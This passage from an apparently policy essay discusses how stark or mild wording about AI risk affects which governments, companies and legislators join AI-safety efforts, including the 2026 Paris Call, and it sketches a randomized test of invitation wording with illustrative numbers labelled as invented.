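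People who favor moderate wording could cite these changes as evidence that a government that dislikes the word "safety" may still pay experts to test AI models under another name, and that an official who would ignore a group worried about extinction may listen to a body concerned with cyberattacks. The British institute's example also suggests that a new name need not mean milder warnings. In December 2025 it wrote that, in the worst case, AI could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control." Hunt used that phrase in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to argue for halting the development of superintelligence.

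Westminster Brief records that a peer cited the same phrase in January 2026, along with a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency. Burnham also relied on the institute when he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Politicians seem to find stark claims easier to repeat when security bodies back them. The institute's new name may have had little effect by itself, since lawmakers might have trusted the same government scientists under the old name.

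The new name hasn't guaranteed cooperation either. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* notes that developers work with the institute voluntarily. In September 2026, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. That is one case, and Anthropic might have done the same if the government had kept the word "safety" in the name.

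Some audiences distrust the word "security" too. When US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the American center's name change, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center has since changed its name again to include "Super Intelligence," the term that Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence." The center gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American names probably reflect what each administration wanted from the center more than what persuades people to support it.

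### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries were France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by stating a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all."

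The text still covers serious dangers. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that signers agreed to study malicious uses of AI, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and scenarios in which people lose control of it. Developers promised to let independent experts evaluate their systems and to create ways to shut those systems down.

The promises are voluntary, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau has no objection to the text but says it will never work without regulators to enforce it.

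Governments and companies usually negotiate a text before they sign it, so the mild wording may only reflect what these partners had already decided to accept, rather than explain why they joined. Other recent statements suggest that stark wording wasn't the main obstacle.

| Text | How it describes the danger | What signers promise | Who signed and who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Human extinction | Nothing specific | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed |
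| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Mildly | Few safety measures | China signed; the US and UK did not |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats | Voluntary controls and outside assessments | Leaders of Google and Meta signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | Voluntary evaluations and shutdown mechanisms | OpenAI and Anthropic signed; Google and Meta did not |

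The US and the UK declined to sign the February 2025 Paris statement, the mildest of these statements. The UK said that the text didn't do enough to address "harder questions around national security," although ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) suggests that it may also have wanted to please the US. Both countries and China had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which was more direct about the possibility of losing control of AI, as Transformer's *Leaked* shows.

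Six weeks before Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, their leaders signed the White House accord, which asks companies to commission outside assessments, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). A rejection of all voluntary commitments on AI safety can therefore hardly explain their absence. They may have cared more about who was asking or a particular promise. France didn't sign a call by leaders from more than 20 countries for human oversight of AI, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports, but it led its own initiative seven weeks later.

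Describing a danger mildly is also different from asking for little. Campaigners could warn of extinction in a text that requests only a study, or describe a security risk in one that requires companies to stop training their largest models. Companies would probably find the second harder to sign. If campaigners soften the warning to attract partners, they may therefore give up its main point without making their demands any more acceptable.

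### What each partner stands to lose

A skeptical institution can object to stark language about AI and still be willing to discuss the risk. One example is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. In a statement to a US Senate forum on December 6, 2023, its analyst Omaar (2023) criticized the phrase "God-like AI," which the investor Ian Hogarth had used in the *Financial Times*. Omaar compared the phrase to fears that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and argued that apocalyptic religious language "only serves to prevent good-faith efforts to address potential risk scenarios."

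Yet Omaar thought policymakers should prepare for those scenarios, because they couldn't know which experts were right. The statement proposed an institute to detect human-level AI, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. This suggests some skeptical institutions would work with campaigners on the same danger if the campaigners described it differently. But Omaar gave no example of a project that apocalyptic language had stopped, and the phrase didn't end Hogarth's influence. Two months after his article appeared, the British government chose him to lead the task force that became its AI Safety Institute.

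An elected lawmaker who gives a stark warning about AI mainly risks ridicule from voters, colleagues and journalists. She can limit that by attributing the warning to a scientist. A minister has less freedom to give such a warning, because if he says that AI could kill everyone, people will ask why he still allows companies to build it. He may also want those companies to invest in his country.

The greater risk for a government testing institute is losing access. It needs companies to share their models and politicians to fund it, and an alarming prediction that proved wrong could lead both to stop. But its reputation would also suffer if the institute found a serious danger and described it so cautiously that nobody acted.

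An AI company that warns of extinction gives customers, investors and regulators a reason to ask why it continues developing AI, but silence can also be risky because investors may later complain that the company hid a danger. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Anthropic named "existential risk to humanity" as a risk factor in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A company that has already told investors this risks less by signing a stark public statement, although it may still resist binding limits.

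Universities, charities and think tanks rely mostly on their reputation for good judgment. A children's charity that joins a campaign for safer chatbots may have donors who never agreed to support a ban on superintelligence. If a newspaper says everyone in the coalition thinks the world is ending, the charity could lose donations even though it never made that claim. Campaigners could reduce this risk by letting partners support a single measure without endorsing the coalition's other views.

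### Testing the wording of meeting requests

A campaign could test stark invitations against milder ones on the United States' 7,400 or so state legislators, many of whom vote on AI laws. It could offer half of them a briefing on how AI might cause human extinction and the other half a briefing on how it might threaten national security. Britain is no longer a good place for this test because ControlAI has already written to its lawmakers.

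Both emails should come from the same person, be the same length and cite equally respected experts. To avoid misleading anyone, each could mention both dangers but put a different one in the subject line and opening sentence. Every legislator who accepts would receive the same briefing and request to sign a statement.

The researchers should count signatures among everyone they emailed, including those who never replied. These invented results show why.

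| | Extinction first | Security first |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators emailed | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Accepted a meeting | 296 (8%) | 444 (12%) |
| Signed after the meeting | 148 | 178 |
| Share of meetings that led to a signature | 50% | 40% |
| Share of all legislators emailed who signed | 4.0% | 4.8% |

The security email brought 148 more people to the briefing than the extinction email did, and won 30 more signatures. The extinction email had a higher success rate in meetings, but that may be because it put doubters off attending.

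With 3,700 legislators in each group, the test could reliably detect a gap in signatures of about 1.4 percentage points. Researchers would need more than 10,000 in each group to detect a smaller gap, such as 4.0 versus 4.8 percent signing, so they would have to combine results from several countries. They would need only about 900 in each group to detect the difference between 8 and 12 percent acceptance.

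The campaign could also randomly choose whether to begin each briefing with extinction or security, once legislators had agreed to meet, and then ask for the same law. That would separate the framing's effect on persuading legislators from its effect on whether they agree to meet. With about 740 meetings, the campaign could reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in the share who sign.

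A year later, the researchers should check which legislators have spoken publicly, sponsored a bill or voted for one. They could also ask an unrelated AI safety organization to send all 7,400 legislators the same invitation. If those who had received the extinction email accepted less often than the others, the email would have reduced goodwill toward other organizations.

The same method would work with thousands of universities, unions and charities, but there are too few leading AI companies to divide into groups. Researchers could learn more about those companies if successive drafts of agreements like the Paris Call were published. If companies deleted a sentence about losing control of AI but kept a promise to stop training dangerous models, the stark wording was probably the problem. Softer language wouldn't have helped if they deleted the promise and kept the sentence.
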